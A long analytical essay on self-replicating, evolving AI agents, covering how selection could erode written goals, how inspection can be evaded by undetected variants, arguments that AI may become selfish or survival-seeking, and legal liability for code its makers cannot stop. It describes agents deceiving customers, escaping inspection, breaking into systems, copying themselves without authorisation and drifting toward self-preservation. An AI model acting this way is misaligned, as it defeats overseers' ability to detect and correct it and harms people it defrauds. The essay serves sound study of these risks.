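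Researchers writing about evolvable AI distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people choose which variants continue, as a farmer chooses which cows to breed. Developers already do this when they generate many versions of a prompt, test them and keep the best. In the ecosystem scenario, the variants that spread continue, whether or not anyone wanted them to. The standard example is Tierra, where parasites evolved that its creator, Ray, had not planned. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the researchers consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe. They also concede that people still maintain AI systems and that no known agent can fully replicate itself.

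Even so, they argue that some current methods are slowly moving towards an ecosystem. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which has a language model rewrite coding agents, tests the new versions and builds on the successful ones. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the tests, so people still decide which agents have offspring. He is right about that, but software now produces the variation, which is the other half of a breeder's work.

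### A 5 percent advantage

Suppose two versions of an agent start with 1,000 copies each, and their owner has told both to earn money honestly. The second version treats a slightly misleading advertisement as honest enough. This brings in a little more money, so it makes 105 copies for every 100 that the first version makes. After n rounds, there are 1.05ⁿ copies of the second version for each copy of the first, and the second version's share of the population is

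1.05ⁿ / (1 + 1.05ⁿ).

The second version makes up 92 percent of the agents after 50 rounds and 99.2 percent after 100. Nobody has rewritten the goal, and both versions may still have the word "honestly" in their instructions, but nearly every agent now acts on the looser reading. If the second version had kept the stricter reading and spread because it used a cheaper server, honesty would have survived. Selection of this kind erodes a written goal only when agents that follow the goal are copied less often.

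The owner could inspect the agents and remove some of the second version's copies each round. Removing about 4.8 percent would cancel that version's advantage, and removing 10 percent would make it shrink. But suppose that one of its original 1,000 copies happens to behave in a way that the inspection misses, and that its descendants inherit this behavior.

| Rounds | Second version's share, no inspection | Share with inspection that one copy evades |
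|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 92% | 7% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 12% |
| 200 | 99.99% | 95% |

The inspection appears to work for the first 50 rounds, but by round 200 it has produced a population that it cannot detect. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the same point with antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. They infer that control over AI reproduction must be centralised and "absolute and complete", in the words of *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

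No one could meet that standard for open-weight models, which anyone can already copy. The table also suggests that imperfect control is worth having, just as antibiotics have saved many lives despite resistance. Even though the inspector never improves the test, the evading agents remain a small minority for more than 100 rounds, so an attentive inspector would have time to find them.

### What happens to a goal that selection ignores

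A written goal can also decay when selection does not preserve it. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested this with tiny language models that passed an inherited text to their offspring, with occasional copying errors. One line carried rules for playing a simple catching game, and only its score in the game determined which offspring continued. It began at about the level of chance and played perfectly after 107 steps. Another line carried 100 facts that had no effect on which offspring continued. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors, and the model's correct answers had fallen from 100 out of 100 to 84.

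A goal that played no part in selection would presumably decay like those facts. The evidence is thin, because each result comes from a single line of very small models, and an AI coding agent wrote the code and ran the experiments under Hintze's supervision. Hintze judges that it is still technically and economically infeasible for large models to reproduce by teaching an offspring.

The same work identifies exact copying as a way to avoid the decay. Software can reduce its copying errors to zero, which no organism can do. Selection also favors accurate copying, since most mutations do harm and accurate copiers leave more working offspring. In one of Hintze's populations, the proportion of exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 percent in 16 generations.

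So an automaton's locked constitution is safe from this kind of decay. But exact copying stops evolution only if it covers everything that affects behaviour, and a child may still inherit memories and instructions that differ from those of other agents.

### Does competition breed selfish agents?

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, made an earlier and bolder version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He claims that competition between companies and between armies already exerts selection on AI, because organisations copy the systems that work and drop the rest. He adds that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and concludes that the most influential agents will probably have little regard for people. In his view, well-meaning designers would not prevent this, because less scrupulous agents would outcompete theirs.

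In Hendrycks's main illustration, one company tells its agent not to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has and more, so it should do at least as well. The rival grows, others copy it, and the stricter instruction becomes rare. Since software can go through many generations in one human generation, Hendrycks expects designers' intentions to lose influence quickly.

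Hendrycks's example limits his argument, because the agent breaks the law when the fines do not exceed the profits. If the authorities catch enough offenders and fine them heavily enough, the unscrupulous agent loses money and its company stops copying it. Law enforcement is therefore one of the selection pressures. Hendrycks could answer that an intelligent agent will get better at avoiding detection, but natural selection alone does not show that enforcement will fail to keep up.

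Boudry and another philosopher, Simon Friederich, replied in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They grant that AI development meets the minimum conditions for natural selection, but deny that selfishness follows. Wolves and poodles both descend from animals that varied and reproduced at different rates, but breeders selected the poodles for different traits. They argue that the more that intelligent planning determines which variants survive, the less the process resembles evolution in the wild, and that companies, customers and regulators mostly want AI that is obedient and helpful. They call this domestication. They do agree with Hendrycks that if superintelligent AI reproduced without supervision, it could gravely endanger human societies.

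### Where domestication is a poor comparison

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry find this too reassuring. They argue that farmers selected for traits such as milk or fruit, which did not help the animal or plant escape human control, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which keeps people in charge of cattle. This simplifies the history somewhat, since breeders also wanted calm animals, which are easier to control. Developers likewise train for obedience as well as ability, but this becomes difficult if the two conflict.

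Boudry answers that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it cannot escape control, however clever it becomes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are a better test. Their tendency to cheat came from training, not from evolution among self-copying agents, but people controlled every stage and still got a result they did not want. OpenAI then withdrew the models, which fits Boudry's claim that developers select against bad behaviour when they see it.

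Breeders can select against a harmful trait only if they notice it. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues point out that breeders of complex AI must judge it by its behaviour in tests, which can miss rare failures. If a variant does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks will miss the problem about 90 percent of the time. A million copies each doing one task a day would produce around 100 disasters daily. Dog breeders also judge by behaviour, but a flaw they miss is not copied into a million identical dogs.

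It also matters who the breeder is. The PNAS paper describes the many users and competitors who alter open-weight models as more like an ecology than a farm. Boudry replies that countless people bred dogs and crops without central direction, and that breeders who want different things are less likely to converge on one dangerous type. This argument is persuasive when the breeders' preferences differ. But when they all reward the same thing, such as engagement or quick profit, their independent choices can push in one direction and produce side effects that no one chose. This happened on a small scale with Spore.fun's traders.

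The useful distinction may be whether anyone inspects variants and can stop a bad one from being copied further. This is a matter of degree, so Rana and Singh (2026) want it measured. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, they propose an "evolvability risk assessment" of the whole system around a model, because regulators cannot apply rules for ecosystems until they can tell when a system has become one.

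### Parasites, and who pays for the computing

The rabies virus has no brain, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that an evolving program can likewise exploit people without being cleverer than they are, as long as it finds a weakness, such as the wish for affection and attention that current chatbots already satisfy.

Rabies shows that intelligence does not guarantee safety, but the virus acquired its abilities over a very long history of infecting animals, whereas AI has spent its whole history under human selection. Boudry makes a similar point about the PNAS paper's warning of a "Wuhan moment", since the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved to spread. Müller and colleagues say he misread them, and that they meant people knew before the pandemic how new diseases arise and could have regulated those routes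 more strictly.

The comparison with living things also fails in how each gets its resources. A virus takes resources from its host without consent, but someone has to pay for an AI system's computing and can stop paying, unless the system steals that computing, as the Toronto worm did.

Variation also differs, because biological mutations are random, whereas an agent can design a change, test it and pass on what it has learned. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), by the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, compares this to bacteria that pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria instead of waiting for the right mutation. Designed variation could make AI evolve much faster than any organism. People can also examine designed changes, since a developer can require approval for each change to an agent's code.

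If AI did begin to reproduce in the wild, Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The contest could still do great damage, as NotPetya did. His rule also does not cover the PNAS paper's example of cyanobacteria, which were not parasites but released oxygen that made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life. A growing population of programs might similarly do harm without exploiting anyone directly, by using electricity and computers that people need.

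None of this shows how close the danger is. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite the Palisade experiment as a case of "unauthorized self-copying", but Palisade had told its agents to break in and install the copies. They also appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that people must prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. The principle does not go that far, because it covers only cost-effective measures. Requiring a person's approval before an agent copies itself would probably qualify, but absolute control of all copying might not.

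### Yamakawa's society of digital life forms

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to prevent a self-sustaining population of AI, while Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, asks how such a population could live in peace. In *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies* (2024), he predicts that superintelligence will arrive within about a decade and self-sustaining digital life forms decades or centuries later. He thinks their society would be too large and complex for people to manage, so it would have to keep order itself.

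In his view, autonomy would not be enough, because the trouble comes from how life reproduces. Organisms make more organisms like themselves, and each pursues its own advantage. If a population starts with one program and doubles every day, it fills a million computers in 20 days. On day 19 half the computers are still free, so the programs have little to fight over, but after day 20 every new copy must displace an old one. With powerful enough weapons, such a fight could destroy everyone, including bystanders.

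Yamakawa expects that even digital life forms built to serve human welfare would become more concerned with their own survival over time, because surviving makes almost any goal easier to achieve.

His solution is to give up exponential copying. The society would design individuals when it needed them, and they would not have to resemble their parents. They could lie dormant when there was no work, and stored data would preserve knowledge without the need to keep many copies running. Reliable communication would reduce suspicion. The society would share resources thriftily and in line with "common goals".

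Yamakawa's society is vulnerable to any individual that refuses to go dormant. If one used the time to make 5 percent more copies than its peers, its descendants would make up most of the population before long. The society therefore works only if something can stop individuals from copying themselves at will. In effect, this is a breeder scenario with the society as breeder, and it has the same problem of evasion. Yamakawa also predicts that goals shift towards survival, which is another reason to doubt that the common goals would last.

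### Could all life share a goal?

Yamakawa's diagram of the argument does not specify the common goals, but everything in it serves to keep living societies from destroying one another and to help them last. The continued existence of life is therefore the natural candidate. It is also attractive because a being with almost any other aim has some reason to support it.

The common goal would rule out nuclear war and the exhaustion of the planet, but it gives little guidance beyond that. Hardly anyone would want it to count the eradication of smallpox as a loss. The goal also needs a unit for counting life. If every running program counts as a life, an agent could serve the goal by filling a data centre with copies of itself. If only kinds of life count, one stored file counts as much as a billion running copies, and keeping a set of genome records might count as preserving a rainforest. Choosing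 the unit would reopen the dispute between biological and digital life that the common goal was supposed to end.

Even beings that agreed on the unit could fight. Two agents might both sincerely want life to continue but disagree about whether a new power station endangers it. A shared goal removes conflicts over ends but not over risk, and the reliable communication Yamakawa describes would help with conflicts over risk only if the evidence were good enough to settle them.

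It is also unclear who would have the standing to set such a goal. Yamakawa mentions the idea that humanity can use its position as creator to shape AI's values, but that position gives humanity an advantage rather than a right, and in practice a few companies would hold it. No one could consult the digital life forms beforehand because they would not exist yet. Their later agreement would mean little if their makers had designed them to agree. Animals would be affected as much as anyone but cannot take part.

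The best available option might be for people to set provisional limits through public institutions, on behalf of everyone affected, and revise them later. A limit on copying is easier to agree on and to check than a purpose for all life. It would also address the cause of conflict that Yamakawa identifies.

### The breeder's duty

A person who sets up a selection process may be partly responsible for a harmful goal it produces, even if nobody wrote that goal. People would not usually excuse a dog breeder completely just because she did not choose a puppy's temperament. If she mates the most aggressive dogs in each litter, she is responsible for their descendants' aggression because she chose the standard for selecting parents, even though she could not have predicted how any one descendant would behave.

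Unwanted side effects are a harder case. A breeder who selects for flat faces may get dogs that struggle to breathe. She may not have known this would happen with the first litter, but if she sees the problem and breeds from the same dogs again, she has accepted it.

On this view, a person's responsibility depends on what she could decide and what she had reason to know at the time. This is compatible with Matthias's premise about control, because someone running a selection process controls the measure of success, even though she does not control each variant. She also controls whether the copying continues, as long as she can stop it.

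One of Hintze's experiments, which selected parents for how fast they replicated, shows how much can depend on the measure used for selection. A mutant that barely trained its offspring replicated very fast and took 99 of the 100 places for parents in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. Nobody wanted this outcome, but it followed from the measure, and anyone who now uses the same measure has been warned. It did no harm because the experiment ran in a sealed environment, a precaution breeders can take even when they cannot foresee what they will get.

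The comparison is less helpful when there are many breeders. Boudry argues that if a company breeds AI to be addictive, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does with cigarettes. If so, the company that chose to select for engagement is far more responsible than a user whose clicks slightly favoured one variant, since the user could not have changed the outcome by behaving differently. But when thousands of hobbyists alter and share an open-weight model, there may be no one in the company's position. Whoever published the model made the process possible but did not run it, so their share of the responsibility is smaller and depends on how clearly they could see the danger.

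Nobody chooses which digital life forms survive in an ecosystem, but somebody may have released the first copy. That person is more like someone who releases a foreign species on an island than like a breeder. *Robot Evolution* (2021), on the ethics of robots that reproduce, observes that such robots could do significant harm with only animal-level intelligence, and that the main difficulty in anticipating the risks is that the system keeps evolving. The person releasing the system knows this beforehand, so her inability to predict its later goals is a reason not to release it and a poor excuse if she does. If she also gave up the means of stopping the copies, she is responsible for that decision too, because she made it while she still had control.

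## Court cases about code its makers could not stop

Courts have already dealt with people who released code and could not take it back. The three best-known cases did not involve AI. In the first, a student's program copied itself much faster than he expected. In the second, developers built a money-mixing service that nobody could alter, and in the third, the founders of a trading service handed it over to its users. Each case suggests a different reason for holding someone responsible: releasing the code, continuing to profit from it, or helping to run it.

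### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell when he wrote the Internet worm of 1988. According to the appeals court in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how weak computer network security was. He meant the worm to spread widely but use so little computing time that nobody would notice it.

Morris foresaw that too many copies would slow a computer down, so the worm asked each machine whether it already had one. But an administrator could have kept the worm out by programming a machine to answer "yes" falsely, so he made the worm copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes". He expected few extra copies because each one stopped running when its computer was shut down, typically every week or two. But the worm asked far more often than he had expected. A machine that answered "yes" 700 times between restarts, for example, would collect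 about 100 extra copies.

He released the worm on 2 November from a computer at MIT, to hide where it came from, and soon saw that he could not control it. He and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

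The law at the time punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes damage, or keeps others from using them, resulting in a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the whole sentence, so prosecutors had to prove he meant to do harm. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard his case, disagreed, mainly because of the law's history. The 1984 version had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. In 1986 Congress replaced it with the stricter word "intentionally", which it placed only before the access. Congress had wanted to spare people who stumbled into someone else's files, so its concern was how they got in, not what happened afterwards.

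The section could instead have been read as requiring the harm to be deliberate too, since a House committee had called the offence "malicious damage". Congress has since rewritten the section to treat intended, reckless and other damage differently.

Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authority, because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court answered that he had designed the worm to enter computers where he had no account. It upheld his conviction and his sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, plus the costs of his supervision.

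The case supports a rule that a person who deliberately releases a program to enter other people's machines is responsible for the damage, even if it is far worse than he intended and he tries to stop it. The rule would cover anyone who released an adaptive worm like the Toronto prototype, because that person would still have intended it to break in, even though the worm chooses its own attacks.

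The rule is much less useful when an agent starts breaking into systems on its own. Someone who tells an agent to earn money honestly does not intend a break-in, and the 1986 Congress did not want to punish access that was "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless". On the public evidence, nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. An owner who learns of one break-in and leaves the agent running is in a weaker position, because a jury might infer that she accepted further break-ins.

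### A mixer nobody could unplug

Morris's worm stopped when people restarted their computers, but nothing similar could stop Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain. Tornado Cash is a mixer, which hides where cryptocurrency came from. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), a judgment of another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, explains how it works. A user deposits, say, 100 ether into a smart contract that holds identical deposits from many people, and receives a password. The user later uses the password to withdraw 100 ether to a different wallet. If only one person has used the pool, anyone can match the deposit with the withdrawal. With five users, an observer who knows nothing else has a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly.

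The developers could originally change the pools. In 2020 they held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants that irreversibly removed their power to change at least twenty of the contracts. Two years later the US Treasury's sanctions office blacklisted Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued, including one who had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers.

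The Treasury relied on a 1977 law that lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Willett took property to mean something a person can own, which requires at least some control over it and usually the right to keep others out. Nobody controlled the pools or had the right to keep others out of them. Even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force.

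The Treasury replied that its own rules defined property to include "contracts of any nature" and "services of any nature". Willett found that the pools were not contracts, because a contract needs two parties and the pools had nobody on the other side. A lower court had compared them to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. He answered that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, unplug it or destroy it, whereas the developers would have been "powerless to stop" the pools even if they had wanted to. He also found that the pools were not services, because no human effort went into running them. They were more like tools, and they did nothing until somebody made a deposit or entered a password.

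Willett acknowledged that this left some dangerous technology beyond the reach of sanctions, but said only Congress could fix that. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet*.

The ruling interprets one law and doesn't decide whether the makers of such code are innocent. It also depends on the makers having given up all control of the code. The law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that many groups running blockchain services keep some control, and that the reasoning would not seem to protect them. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* points out that making contracts upgradeable may expose them to sanctions again. A developer who only wanted to avoid sanctions would therefore have a reason to leave out the ability to fix mistakes.

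Most AI agents would not benefit from this ruling. The pools run on Ethereum itself, but the computers that run an agent's language model are property, as is the money in the agent's wallet.

A self-modifying agent would still be difficult to classify. Willett describes two kinds of smart contract: those that a person or group manages and can change, and those that nothing can change. An agent that could rewrite its own code, when no person could, would be neither. Willett said that the pools had no owner because nobody could control them, and that reasoning might fit such an agent. But his reason for calling the pools tools would fit badly, because an agent can act without waiting for a customer.

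### Pertsev and Storm

The developers could not use the same argument to escape prosecution. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted one of them, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. CoinDesk's *Tornado Cash Developer Alexey Pertsev Appeals Guilty Verdict* (2024) quotes the court as saying that Tornado Cash "does not pose any barrier" to people who want to launder criminal money. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*, the court also confiscated €1.9 million in cryptocurrency and a Porsche, and the judge called Tornado Cash a tool intended for criminals "by its nature and design".

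That is a harsher view than Willett took. He cited figures tying nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 to laundering, which is a large share, but the figures do not account for the rest. The Dutch court's reasoning is stronger if it rests on the missing barrier, since the developers chose how the mixer worked while they could still change it. They could not then use their later inability to intervene as a defence, because they had caused it.

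Pertsev appealed within days. A court released him under electronic monitoring in February 2025 so he could prepare his appeal. No ruling appears to have been published.

In New York, prosecutors charged another developer, Roman Storm, with conspiring to launder money, to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business and to evade sanctions. In August 2025 a jury convicted him on the licensing charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that the sanctions charge concerned his conduct after August 2022, when prosecutors say he kept operating the service although the Treasury had blacklisted it.

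Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him. At a hearing on 9 April 2026, she asked a prosecutor whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime, and he said no. She also asked whether maintaining it was a crime, and told him, "You were better off before you started talking," when he suggested that it could be.

In their written case, prosecutors say that Storm deployed, maintained and updated Tornado Cash and collected millions in fees, knowing that sanctioned hackers were using it. His lawyers argue that knowing about misuse does not prove criminal intent. They rely on the Supreme Court's ruling in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*, about an internet provider whose customers pirated music. According to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*, they also say that he was only looking after a lawful business that ordinary people used.

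Nobody could change Tornado Cash's pools, but Storm could still maintain other parts of it. Willett describes a separate set of contracts that dealt with fees. Ethereum charges for each withdrawal, and users who paid from a known wallet would have revealed who they were. Middlemen called relayers paid the charge for them and took a cut. A registry, which people could still alter, charged the relayers a fee and passed it to holders of the project's token, TORN, who had locked up their tokens to vote. The pools themselves paid the developers nothing, but people could run and profit from the system around them.

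The last clear account of Storm's position dates from just after the April hearing. He was free on $2 million bail with one conviction, Failla had several weeks to rule on the acquittal, and prosecutors had asked to retry him on the other two charges between 5 and 12 October 2026. The government was also sending mixed signals. Crypto Valley Journal reports that a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime, and that the department would not bring new cases over truly decentralised services.

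If courts accept the prosecution's theory, someone who keeps maintaining software and earning from it is responsible for that conduct, even if he can no longer change its core code. The theory fits the agents that Qu and colleagues expect to see first, which send their developers a share of what they earn. A developer who knows that the payments come from fraud and keeps taking them would be in a position much like the one prosecutors say Storm was in.

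This rule is weak because it depends on what the developer knows. Storm's mixer did the same thing every day, and the Treasury had publicly said who was using it. If an agent drifted from honest work into phishing, as Qu and colleagues warn it might, its developer would see only the same weekly payment. She would have to inspect the agent's work to learn of the change, and the rule gives her a reason not to, because it punishes only those who know. The rule also doesn't cover a developer who takes no payment and does no maintenance.

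### Punishing a maker without stopping the code

Tornado Cash went on processing transactions while Pertsev was in prison. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, treat it as the standard example of an incapacitation gap. They argue that retribution, deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation, the four traditional aims of punishment, all fail for decentralised AI. Retribution fails if nobody can find a person to blame, and the other three fail because punishing a person has no effect on the running system.

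The Tornado Cash case supports only part of this. Dutch prosecutors had a person to blame and the court convicted him, so retribution did not fail. Imprisoning him could also have deterred other developers from building something similar, though it could not deter code already running. The confiscation took some of his property, and a developer in prison would struggle to launch a second version. But none of this protected anyone from the existing pools, and protection matters most if an agent is still doing harm.

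The code can also keep running while fewer people use it. Hu and Rong cite a study by Cristodaro and colleagues that found the sanctions sharply reduced the volume of transactions because intermediaries complied, although the contracts stayed in place. A mixer is particularly vulnerable to losing users because it hides people well only if many of them use it. An agent that depends on sales to customers would also be harmed if intermediaries refused to deal with it, but one that stole its computing would not need their cooperation.

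In the same paper, Hu and Rong say that Spore.fun's deployers cannot terminate its agents, overlooking the kill switch in their own earlier study. The mistake matters because a judge can order a maker who still has a kill switch to use it, and punish her if she refuses, but that order would be useless for someone in Pertsev's position. The law could have made him prevent the harm only before the ceremony that made the pools immutable.

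### Ooki DAO: suing the people who vote

The founders of bZeroX, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, gave up control by passing it to other people rather than destroying it. Their company ran a blockchain service that let customers make leveraged cryptocurrency trades, which are funded partly with borrowed money. The company had not registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of derivatives markets, and did not check customers' identities. In August 2021 the founders transferred the keys that controlled the service to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members make decisions by voting with tokens on a blockchain. The group was later renamed Ooki DAO. Kistner had told the community that, after the transfer, the company would be unable to do anything if regulators asked it to comply.

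The handover did not work as he had hoped. In September 2022 the company and both founders settled with the CFTC for $250,000, and the CFTC sued the DAO for carrying on the same business. The DAO had no registration, office or directors, which raised the question of whether it could be sued at all.

Judge William Orrick, of the federal court in northern California, ruled in December 2022 that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association. In California law this is a group of people who have joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose, such as an unregistered club. A court can treat such a group as a single body if it acts under a common name and fairness requires it. Ooki's token holders shared the purpose of running the service and voted on how to run it. Orrick also accepted that the CFTC had properly notified the DAO by sending the papers through the help box on its website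 and posting them in its forum. The CFTC had separately served the two founders, who still held tokens.

Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment. He imposed a penalty of $643,542, permanently banned the DAO from trading and registering in CFTC-regulated markets, and ordered it and its web hosts to take down its website. Because no defendant contested the facts, he accepted the CFTC's account as true, so the case is a weaker precedent than one that both sides argued. It does show that a group cannot avoid a lawsuit simply by having no legal form.

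The judgment was against the DAO and did not order any individual voter to pay. Voters could still be liable under the CFTC's theory. The agency defined the association as the token holders who had voted, and it said in its settlement with the founders that members of a profit-making association are personally liable for its debts. CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because this would discourage people from taking part in governance. Her objection is a good one, because the definition, read literally, would include somebody who cast a single vote against breaking the law but leave out a large investor who profited from every trade and never voted.

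A fairer test would be what a vote could change. Ooki's voters together held the keys to the service and could have altered it. Holders of Tornado Cash's tokens could vote on new projects and some optional features but had no power over the pools, and Willett notes that most had never taken the steps needed to vote. People who voted on the purpose of a Spore.fun agent's offspring had more influence than Tornado Cash's token holders, but less than the developers who could switch the agent off.

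Holding people responsible for code they help control works best when the code changes only if they change it. Suppose token holders vote to have an agent sell advertising, and a month later it revises its own strategy and starts to deceive customers. The voters did not choose the deception. They are responsible for failing to stop it if they still can by voting, but if the agent no longer takes their instructions, a judgment against the group will not change what it does. An agent could also buy governance tokens and vote. A court would then have to decide whether an association can include a member that is not a person, and who pays that member's share of any damages.

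Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, worry that responsibility for decentralised agents is spread across too many parties for ordinary oversight to work. In these cases, courts and regulators picked out designers and voters by looking at what each had done. But according to the authorities, each had deliberately taken part in the conduct at issue. Someone who released an agent with honest instructions, took none of its earnings and kept no say in its decisions could escape all three rules if the agent later committed fraud. She may still have been careless in releasing it, and carelessness is mainly a matter for civil law.

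## Who would pay under present law: one harm followed through the rules

Suppose someone using the name Heron downloads an open-weight model and a free harness, gives the resulting agent $500 and the goal "keep earning", and leaves with no way to stop it. The agent rents servers, does small jobs and copies itself, and its copies do the same. A third-generation copy poses as a wholesaler and offers coffee machines to a shopkeeper in Lyon. She pays 8,000 euros in advance, and the machines never arrive.

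Heron did not intend a fraud, took none of the money and has no say in what the copies do, so the rules from the Morris, Tornado Cash and Ooki cases probably don't apply to him. But civil law can make people pay without proof of bad intent. The shopkeeper might seek compensation from Heron, the developers of the model or the harness, the company hosting the copy, the payment service, anyone who receives the copy's income, or the copy itself. A French court would probably apply French law, including the EU rules that bind France, because she lost the money there. The same harm to a shopkeeper in Sacramento, under California law, serves as a comparison.

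### Why the type of loss matters

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) seems to fit this case well. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer compensate people harmed by a defect, even if the manufacturer took every care. According to its preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the resulting harm. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

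None of this helps the shopkeeper. The directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, and it excludes property used only for work. She lost money without any injury or damage to her belongings. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and the preamble lists it among the harms that do not trigger liability by themselves.

If the copy had instead wiped her family photographs, the directive could apply, but it covers only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. That is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law, and if France missed it, she could not normally rely on the directive against a private company. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion protects volunteers who write a harness, but it is less clear whether it protects a company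 that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services, or one like Conway Research, which gives away a harness and sells the computing that the harness uses.

California also holds manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but not for pure economic loss. Ordinary negligence claims face a similar obstacle. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers because of a huge gas leak nearby, since the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. The law makes an exception for claimants who have a special relationship with the defendant, usually one that arises from a transaction meant to affect the claimant.

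French law is more generous. Anyone whose carelessness causes a loss must compensate for it, with no general exception for pure economic loss. If the shop were in Munich, a negligence claim of this kind would normally fail under German law, so the answer varies within the EU.

### The rules written for AI

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped claimants prove causation by letting courts presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output. The claimant would first have had to prove the fault, that it had probably influenced the output, and that the output had caused her loss. The shopkeeper would still have had to find Heron and prove that he was careless.

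The EU's AI Act applies, but it gives victims no right to compensation. It assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. Heron assembled a system and ran it to make money, so he may be both, although it is doubtful whether an agent that nobody supervises is still under anyone's authority.

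The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, not to selling coffee machines. But providers must design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. A copy posing as a human wholesaler suggests that somebody neglected this duty. The shopkeeper could cite the breach as evidence of carelessness and plausibly say that she would never have paid an AI in advance.

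California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that it did so autonomously. The law creates no new duty, so the victim must still prove everything she had to prove before. Defendants can also still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame somebody else. Heron could not argue that the agent acted by itself, but he could still argue that he could not have foreseen that a copy of a copy would do this. The two arguments are so similar that the law's effect will depend on how strictly judges distinguish them.

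### Heron

In France, the shopkeeper would have to prove that Heron released the agent carelessly and that this caused her loss. There is good evidence that he was careless, because he gave the agent an open-ended goal of making money, set no limits on how it could do so and kept no way to stop it. He did not need to foresee this particular fraud, since researchers had already warned that an agent seeking income might turn to phishing. He also chose software that copies itself, which weakens any argument that two generations of copies separate him from the harm.

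French law also has a stricter rule that makes the keeper of a thing pay for damage it causes, without proof of fault. A claim under this rule would be weaker because it is unsettled whether software counts as a thing. The keeper is also whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing, and Heron could say that he gave all of that up.

In California, a negligence claim would probably fail because the loss is purely economic, and a fraud claim would fail because Heron did not mean to deceive anyone. A contract claim is more promising. Under California's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a program can form a contract with a person even if no human on the program's side knew about it. If the copy was acting for Heron, then Heron broke a promise to deliver coffee machines, and the shopkeeper would not have to prove that Heron was careless. No court seems to have decided whether a copy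 made by another copy still acts for the person who started the first one.

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, as a guide to the problems. He does not claim that it applies directly to software. Under that law, an agent may normally appoint a subagent only in an emergency or if it reasonably believes its principal consents. If the same rule applied to copies, Heron's choice of a self-copying harness would be good evidence of consent. A principal is also liable for negligence in selecting or supervising an agent, but only for foreseeable harm. Kolt doubts whether that limit suits software whose behaviour is so hard to predict.

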